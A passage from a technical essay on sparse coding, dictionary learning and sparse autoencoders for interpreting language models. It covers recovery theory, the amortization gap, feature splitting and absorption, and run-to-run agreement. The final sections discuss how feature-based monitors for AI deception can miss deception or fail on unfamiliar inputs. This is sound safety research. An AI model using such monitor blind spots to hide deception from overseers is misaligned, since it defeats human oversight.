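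(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

Suppose this holds for 2k nonzero weights with δ below 1. Two different codes with k nonzero weights each cannot then give the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero weights and D would have to map it to zero. If δ is small enough, basis pursuit also finds the code. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability when

d ≥ C·k·ln(n/k)

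for some constant C. In simulations, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that ℓ1 recovery began to succeed at a C of about 2. The table applies these results to 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions.

| Basis for recovery | Most nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a typical random dictionary | 5 |
| Smallest possible coherence | 33 |
| Compressed-sensing threshold for a random dictionary, C = 2 | about 400 |

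Another approach assumes random codes instead of a random dictionary. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives a theorem that, under this assumption, basis pursuit succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−1/(8μ²k)). The theorem adds little at this size, because even with the smallest possible coherence, the bound is above zero only up to 46 nonzero weights.

The threshold also shows why the readout method matters. With a million features, 100 of them active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and a single linear map needs about 20,000. Both figures omit constant factors. With C = 2, sparse recovery needs about 1,840 dimensions, still well within the 4,096 of a typical language model.

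A trained network's dictionary is not random, and nobody can efficiently check whether it has the restricted isometry property. Ben-Haim et al. (2010) point out in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees* that computing the restricted isometry constant δ is NP-hard in general, while computing coherence only requires comparing pairs of atoms. Nelson and colleagues propose checking the property only for sets of atoms that the data use, taking the atoms of two observed codes at a time. They prove that the codes are nearly unique if the property holds for these sets and the data contain enough different combinations of features. This result applies only to the data distribution in question, not to every possible activation.

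### Why the weights come out too small

Real activations never match a sparse code exactly. The usual remedy is the lasso, which allows some error and puts a price λ on the weights:

minimize ½‖h − Dx‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

The penalty keeps the method from using extra atoms to fit noise, but it also shrinks the weights of the real ones. If h is exactly d₁ and λ is 0.1, the objective with only the first atom in use is ½(1 − x₁)² + 0.1x₁, which is smallest at x₁ = 0.9. Lowering the weight slightly from 1 adds almost nothing to the squared error but reduces the penalty at a constant rate.

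When the atoms are perpendicular, the lasso finds each weight by soft-thresholding. It takes the dot product of h with the atom, sets it to zero if its magnitude is at most λ, and otherwise moves it toward zero by λ. With λ = 0.1, an absent feature whose atom has a dot product of 0.08 with the noise therefore gets a weight of zero, but the weight of every present feature shrinks by 0.1. When atoms overlap, the shrinkage also depends on which other atoms are active. In the three-atom example with nonnegative weights, the lasso turns (1, 1, 0) into (0.8, 0.8, 0), shrinking each active weight by 2λ.

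A guarantee also holds with noise, but for fewer nonzero weights. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that the error can stay proportional to the noise. According to *Signal Recovery under Mutual Incoherence Property and Oracle Inequalities* (2018), their condition is μ < 1/(4k − 1). For 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this allows at most 16 nonzero weights, compared with 33 without noise.

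One way to undo the shrinkage is to use the lasso only to choose the atoms, then fit their weights again without the penalty.

### One pass instead of an optimization

FISTA, a standard algorithm for solving the lasso, typically takes 100 to 300 rounds per activation. Each round adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and then applies soft-thresholding. Running this many rounds is slow for the billions of tokens researchers use to study a large model.

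A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the optimization. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU or TopK, the latter of which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The result is the code, and a decoder multiplies it by the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the reconstruction accurate and the code sparse. The encoder resembles a single round of soft-thresholding, with no later rounds to correct for overlap between atoms.

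The three atoms in the plane show what goes wrong. If weights cannot be negative, the ℓ1 problem recovers (1, 1, 0) correctly, since the only other codes are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t positive, and their sums are larger. Now let an encoder take the dot product with each atom and apply a ReLU:

| True code | Dot products | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
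| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the second row and spoils the first.

No other choice of encoder weights would work for both kinds of code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this in general. They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones the amortization gap. The theorem assumes that:

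- every combination of up to K features can occur, with K at least 2;
- the dictionary maps n weights linearly to d dimensions, with K·log(n/K) ≤ d < n;
- the dictionary has the restricted isometry property.

Under these assumptions, an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinear function cannot recover every code exactly. The proof, for a ReLU, goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the ReLU, the encoder's output is a linear function of the true code. Let wᵢⱼ be the amount that one unit of feature j adds to output i.
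2. When feature i occurs alone, output i must equal its weight, so wᵢᵢ = 1.
3. When features i and j occur together, output i must still equal the weight of feature i, so wᵢⱼ = 0.
4. The matrix of these numbers is therefore the identity, which has rank n. But the signal has passed through only d dimensions, so the rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses only outputs that the nonlinear function leaves unchanged, so it also works for TopK. It does not use the restricted isometry property, which only ensures that some other method could recover the codes.

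The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code. It does not quantify the gap, and an encoder may still do well on most of the codes that occur. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with several layers.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. The score was the average correlation between the true weights and the recovered ones, after matching each feature to its best counterpart. When every method had the true dictionary, optimizing each code separately scored highest, and an encoder with a hidden layer scored almost 10 percent higher than the SAE. The advantage of separate optimization may come partly from the signs of the weights. O'Neill and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative numbers.

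### Recovery above the threshold

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, again on synthetic data. They drew random dictionaries for 50, 100 or 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 features active at weights between 0 and 1. They varied the number of dimensions, added no noise, and used the same kind of correlation score.

| Method | Dictionary | How it finds codes | Score with enough dimensions |
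|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA | Known | Optimizes each one | Nearly perfect |
| DL-FISTA | Learned | Optimizes each one | Nearly perfect, but needs more dimensions |
| SAEs | Learned | One pass | 0.2 to 0.5 |

FISTA's score rose sharply once the dimension passed the compressed-sensing threshold, while the SAEs leveled off far below it. But FISTA had the true dictionary and the SAEs had to learn theirs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the one-pass encoder.

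DL-FISTA is a fairer comparison for the SAEs because it also learns its dictionary, by alternating between codes and atoms. With 100 features, 10 of them active, the threshold is about 46 dimensions. In 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA scored about 0.98 with 1,000 samples, while ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000. The coherence guarantee can cover at most five active features for any dictionary of this size, half the number used here.

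To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs the score hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem because its atoms point in the wrong directions.

TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, yet only about half of the atoms its encoder switched on were correct. I read this as the experiment's clearest sign of an amortization gap, because the codes were wrong even though the dictionary was nearly right.

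The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs might have done better with a stronger sparsity penalty. Theirs was 0.0001, a thousandth of FISTA's, and they activated about 90 percent of the atoms when only 10 percent of the features were active, even though JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The data also suited ℓ1 methods unusually well because the dictionary was random, there was no noise and few features were active.

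### Better codes for language models

The true codes for real activations are unknown, so researchers have to use other measures, such as reconstruction error. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) froze the dictionaries of SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and replaced their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit. This greedy method repeatedly adds the best-matching atom and refits all the weights, but it does not solve the ℓ1 problem. Reconstruction error fell by 15 to 25 percent. Since the dictionaries stayed the same, the whole improvement came from better codes, at least as measured by reconstruction. In speed tests, the SAE encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second, while matching pursuit processed about 13,000.

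Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers for eight text-classification tasks on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, and on sparse codes of those activations. Average accuracy was 95.8 percent with DL-FISTA's codes, 94.6 percent with a TopK SAE's codes, and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. DL-FISTA and the SAE use different dictionaries as well as different ways of finding codes, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

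Neither measurement shows that the codes are correct. A classifier can succeed without separating the features, and a wrong code can reconstruct the activation perfectly. In the plane, for example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation.

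## Learning the dictionary: a nonconvex problem with a convex limit

Finding sparse codes is a convex problem only when the dictionary is known. Nobody knows the dictionary of a trained language model, so researchers must learn the atoms and the codes together, and this joint problem is not convex. It becomes convex if the dictionary can grow without limit, but the best dictionary is then little more than a copy of the data.

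### Convex in each part but not in both

A single activation equal to 1 can be reconstructed as the product of one atom d and one weight x, with squared error (1 − dx)². With either variable fixed, the error is a parabola in the other, so it is convex in each variable separately. A function with this property is called biconvex. The error is zero at both (d, x) = (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.56 and the error is 0.32. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the error is not convex in d and x together.

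Requiring every atom to have length 1 does not make the problem convex, because the order of the atoms is arbitrary. If we swap the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) along with their weights, the reconstructions stay the same. But the average of the original and swapped dictionaries contains the atom (0.5, 0.5) twice, so it can reconstruct only points on one line.

The standard approach alternates between improving the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. According to *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011), this generally performs well. But it can stop at a point where neither step helps, even though a better dictionary exists.

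### What happens when the dictionary can grow without limit

Let the columns of H be the activations, and let D and X be the dictionary and the codes. With atoms of length 1, the learning problem is

minimize ½‖H − DX‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute values of the weights in X)

The error depends only on the reconstruction Y = DX. We can therefore optimize over Y directly, if we charge each Y the price of the cheapest way to build it:

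cost(Y) = the smallest sum of absolute weights over all D and X with DX = Y

minimize ½‖H − Y‖² + λ·cost(Y)

This problem is convex if the number of atoms is unlimited. Suppose we have the dictionaries and codes that produce two reconstructions, Y₁ and Y₂, with the lowest penalty. If we put the dictionaries side by side and halve all the weights, we get the midpoint of Y₁ and Y₂ with the average of their penalties, so the lowest penalty for the midpoint is at most that average. The argument fails if the number of atoms is capped, because the combined dictionary may exceed the cap.

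The cost also has a simple formula. A column of Y is a weighted sum of atoms, y = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and each atom has length 1, so

‖y‖ ≤ |x₁| + |x₂| + …

The two sides are equal if we give y its own atom, pointing in the direction of y, with weight ‖y‖. The penalty for Y is therefore the sum of the lengths of its columns.

The problem now splits into minimizing ½‖h − y‖² + λ‖y‖ over y separately for each activation h. The solution points the same way as h and is shorter by λ, or is zero if ‖h‖ ≤ λ. Together, these solutions give the global optimum in closed form, with one atom for each activation and one nonzero weight in each code.

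Other optimal dictionaries are hardly better. The length of a sum of vectors equals the sum of their lengths only when they all point the same way, so at any global optimum each activation uses only atoms along its own direction. Two activations can therefore share an atom only if they lie on the same line through the origin.

For example, suppose that two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce three activations.

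| Activation | Sum of weights, true atoms | Sum of weights, one atom per activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with an extra atom for the two features combined. Nobody could tell from that dictionary alone that the third activation contains the other two.

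In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) prove the same formula, with the data points as rows instead of columns, and call the resulting dictionaries trivial. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) adapts the result to the way people usually train sparse autoencoders, with nonnegative weights and a bias vector b added to every reconstruction. The optimum then needs one atom for each ray from b that contains data farther than λ from b. For small λ, b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

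The number of rays can be much smaller than the number of data points. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, only four were ever active. One-dimensional data needs at most two atoms, pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell uses this to explain why autoencoders often learn pairs of opposite atoms for features that are active most of the time. Activations with thousands of dimensions are unlikely to fall on so few rays, so their optimum probably has close to one atom per data point.

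Real autoencoders are far from this limit. Nelson and colleagues, for instance, trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on 512 million activations, so each atom had to be used for many of them. The cap on the number of atoms therefore produces shared features, and it also makes the problem nonconvex.

Bach and colleagues added a penalty that favors fewer atoms, to keep the dictionary small and the problem convex. They had no efficient algorithm for the new problem, so they relaxed it again, to a semidefinite program. They then tested how well each method removed noise from synthetic data, compared with a standard method based on singular values. On 200 points in 20 dimensions, built from 10 atoms with 2 active at a time, the ordinary nonconvex method reduced the error by 45.5 percent relative to the standard method. The convex method reduced it by 7 percent, or 16.4 percent with a rounding step.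 With 40 atoms, 8 of them active, the nonconvex method did 9.4 percent worse than the standard method, and the convex one was about level with it. Finding a global optimum therefore helped only when the codes were not very sparse or the dictionary was large. The tests did not check whether the learned atoms were correct.

### Why broad features split

Two odd behaviors of sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and feature absorption, follow from the same arithmetic. In feature splitting, a small autoencoder may have a single atom for text in base64, an encoding of data as letters and digits, while a larger one has separate atoms for the letters and the digits. In feature absorption, an atom for a broad concept fails to activate on some examples of that concept for no obvious reason. An atom for words starting with S, for example, may not activate on "short", which has its own atom.

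Suppose a model represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a labrador. Text about labradors then gives the activation (1, 1), and text about other dogs gives (1, 0). If the dictionary's atoms are the model's two directions, the weights sum to 2 for labradors and 1 for other dogs. If the labrador atom points along (1, 1) instead, the sums are 1.41 and 1. The number of atoms and the reconstructions stay the same, but the penalty is lower. The "dog" atom is no longer used for labradors, which is called absorption. If every breed gets its own atom like this, the general "dog" atom disappears, which is called splitting.

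Dorrell proves a general version. Take two atoms at an angle θ to each other, with nonnegative weights x₁ and x₂, that are both inactive on at least one input. At a local optimum of dictionary learning they must satisfy

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest x₂ on inputs where x₁ = 0) / (average x₂ on all inputs)

If "labrador" is never active without "dog", the right-hand side is zero, so cos θ must be 1 and the two atoms must be identical. So an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a broad feature and a narrower one that occurs only when the broad one does. Mutually exclusive features, such as "labrador" and "other dog", easily satisfy the condition if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs activate neither. On this account, absorption is splitting in which one feature covers whatever the others leave out, as "other dog" does here.

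The penalty would break up a hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a single input can be enough to make a pair satisfy the condition. If "labrador" has a weight of 1 on one percent of inputs, one input with "labrador" but not "dog" raises the right-hand side to 100, while the left-hand side never exceeds 2. The test can still detect violations, and it found some when the same autoencoder was applied to computer code and to French and German Wikipedia, which differ from its training text. The theory also describes ideal dictionary learning and leaves out the errors of a one-pass encoder.

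### Where training can get stuck

Dorrell's condition holds at every local optimum, even if a better dictionary exists elsewhere. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study where training may stop short of the best dictionary. Their framework covers sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. They assume that activations are sparse sums of true features, then group the encoder's possible weights into regions within which each true feature activates the same neurons of the autoencoder. The loss in each region is biconvex, meaning it is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed and convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed.

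They give a small example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two neurons, of which only the more active one counts. Suppose neuron 1 responds with strength 1 to both features and neuron 2 is dead. Neuron 1 then does best by outputting the average, (0.5, 0.5), each time. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, although a neuron for each feature would give zero. Small changes to the encoder, the decoder or both don't help, because neuron 2 stays inactive and neuron 1 alone can't get the total below 1.

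Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. If some encoder can produce a given division of the true features among the neurons, and that division gives at least one neuron several features, then there is a point with that division and a positive loss where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve alone within its region. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that training can get trapped at any of these points, because changing both parts at once may still lower the loss, and gradient descent does change both at once. It also doesn't show how often training ends up near one.

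The proofs replace the true loss with an approximation that treats the features one at a time. With n features, each active on at most a fraction p of inputs, the approximation is off by at most n²p² times the largest squared error on any input. It is accurate only when p is far below 1/n, so that two features almost never occur together. In the paper's benchmark, which has 1,000 features and p = 0.01, about ten features are active at once and the bound is 100 times the largest squared error.

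They also derive absorption, but as another of these stopping points rather than as the optimum. Better training should remove absorption if it is only a stopping point, but will make it more common if absorption lowers the penalty. Both explanations may hold, since the loss that Tang and colleagues analyze has no ℓ1 penalty.

Tang and colleagues show that when there are more neurons than features, some solutions achieve a perfect loss, reconstructing each feature exactly, even though no neuron points along a true feature. Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that keeps some atoms close to directions known in advance.

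Anchoring, which requires knowing some of the true features, produced modest gains on synthetic data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. It raised the share of the other features recovered by three kinds of TopK autoencoder from about 84 percent to between 87 and 89 percent, and by transcoders from 23.6 to 25.1 percent. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none of the features with or without it.

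The improvement looked much larger on image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, where the share of recovered features rose from zero to 24 percent. Nobody knows the true features of these embeddings, so Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each image class as a substitute. They also used class averages as the 30 anchors. If different classes have similar averages, an atom anchored to one class will match many others, which may explain part of the gain.

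They also trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and restarted its dead neurons partway through, which lowered the final loss. This is consistent with a trap like the one in the two-neuron example, though a lower loss does not show that the features were better.

### When two training runs must agree

Since nobody can compare a language model's dictionary with the true one, researchers compare dictionaries from separate training runs. A method is identifiable in this sense if every run gives nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders must agree in this way under four conditions:

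- Both reconstruct almost every activation with a squared error of at most ε.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the atoms of any two observed codes taken together.
- Atoms occur in varied combinations. For any two atoms i and j, two codes can have i as their only atom in common, and i can occur in one code and j in another with no atoms in common.
- For each set of atoms that occur together, the weights vary enough to fill a region with positive volume.

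The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does. The last condition was too weak for the proof in an earlier version of the paper. Nelson and colleagues found the error after a conference had accepted the paper, while formalizing the argument in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, and fixed it.

The third condition rules out hierarchies of features, because if "labrador" never occurs without "dog", any two codes that share "labrador" also share "dog". The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that have already split or absorbed such features. The first condition is also far from holding in practice. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the paper's autoencoders left an average error of 15 to 18 percent of an activation's squared length.

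Even when the atoms are stable, the codes may not be. Nelson and colleagues construct dictionaries for which any encoder can be replaced by another that gives the same reconstructions with different active atoms. The three atoms at 120 degrees were a small example. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure whether the codes agree, as well as the atoms.

### How far real dictionaries agree

The table shows their results for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time. They paired the atoms of two runs and computed the average cosine similarity between the atoms in each pair. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

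| Autoencoder | Atom similarity, synthetic data | Code overlap, synthetic data | Atom similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative weights allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with a penalty for overlapping atoms | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

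For the ordinary TopK autoencoder on Pythia, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share roughly 23 of their 40 active atoms. Allowing negative weights raises this to about 31. On synthetic data, all the changes together give almost perfect agreement. On the language model, the last two changes reduce agreement between the codes, although the five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the cause. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there may be no single dictionary to recover.

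Large dictionaries seem to vary more between runs than small ones. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match rate of about 30 percent between runs for large autoencoders. Its own dictionary, for sentences written by a reasoning model, had only 15 atoms, and an average of 93.3 percent of them matched between runs. Two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, so they could be up to about 45 degrees apart.

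*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that longer training does not remove the disagreement. It also finds a large set of stable features in GPT-2, but this set collapses when the autoencoder is trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Stability therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned. Automatic interpretation, in which a language model describes each feature and a test checks the description, could not reliably distinguish the trained model's features from the random model's, which could also get high scores.

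Researchers have proposed several methods to make runs agree more, but the gains claimed for at least one are in doubt. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its own method improves agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. It attributes the gains of an earlier method, archetypal autoencoders, to starting the runs from the same initial values.

### What this means for safety claims

An atom that responds to deception in general will stay inactive on a particular kind of deception if a more specific atom has absorbed that part of it. A company that sees the broad atom stay inactive throughout a safety test could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was not deceiving anyone. Deleting the broad atom would also leave the specific one in place. A second autoencoder, trained with another random seed, might divide deception among its atoms differently.

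Claims that a feature is absent are therefore the hardest to support. They require a dictionary with no relevant gaps, and neither low reconstruction error nor convincing labels are evidence of that. A claim that a certain atom responds to deceptive text is much easier to defend, because anyone can test it on new examples without considering other dictionaries.

Training several autoencoders and keeping only the atoms they share would remove some atoms that arise by chance, but it would not prove that the model uses the remaining ones. For example, the dictionary with one atom per data point comes out the same in every run, yet it contains no features shared between data points. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for some uses and say that their conditions do not guarantee recovery of the true features.

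### Useful without being unique

Arguably, a monitor does not need the one true dictionary. A feature for detecting deception is useful if it activates on deceptive text, and we can test whether it does. Many different directions could separate deceptive from honest text equally well.

Nelson and colleagues have some evidence for this: agreement between runs did not predict usefulness when they tested the four Pythia autoencoders in the table on standard tasks. When a classifier recognized given concepts from a few atoms, accuracy was between 90.6 and 90.9 percent for all four, although the overlap of their codes ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. In another test, where researchers switch off atoms to remove a misleading association from a classifier, the ordinary TopK autoencoder scored highest, at 0.381, while the one whose codes agreed best between runs scored 0.330.

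This evidence is limited to one small language model and four variants of one method. Switching off atoms to correct a classifier also differs from steering what a model writes. If the aim is only to recognize a known concept, the dictionary may be unnecessary. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers did slightly better on the raw activations than on an autoencoder's codes.

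The reply also covers only the kinds of input on which someone has tested the monitor. In Dorrell's experiments, one feature responded to islands and beaches in English text, but in code it fired inside nested indentation. A monitor built on such a feature could pass every test on prose and still fail on code. Dorrell suggests checking the optimality condition, which takes little compute, as a warning that a dictionary no longer fits its input. The warning would have worked in that experiment, because on code the feature fired only when another one did.
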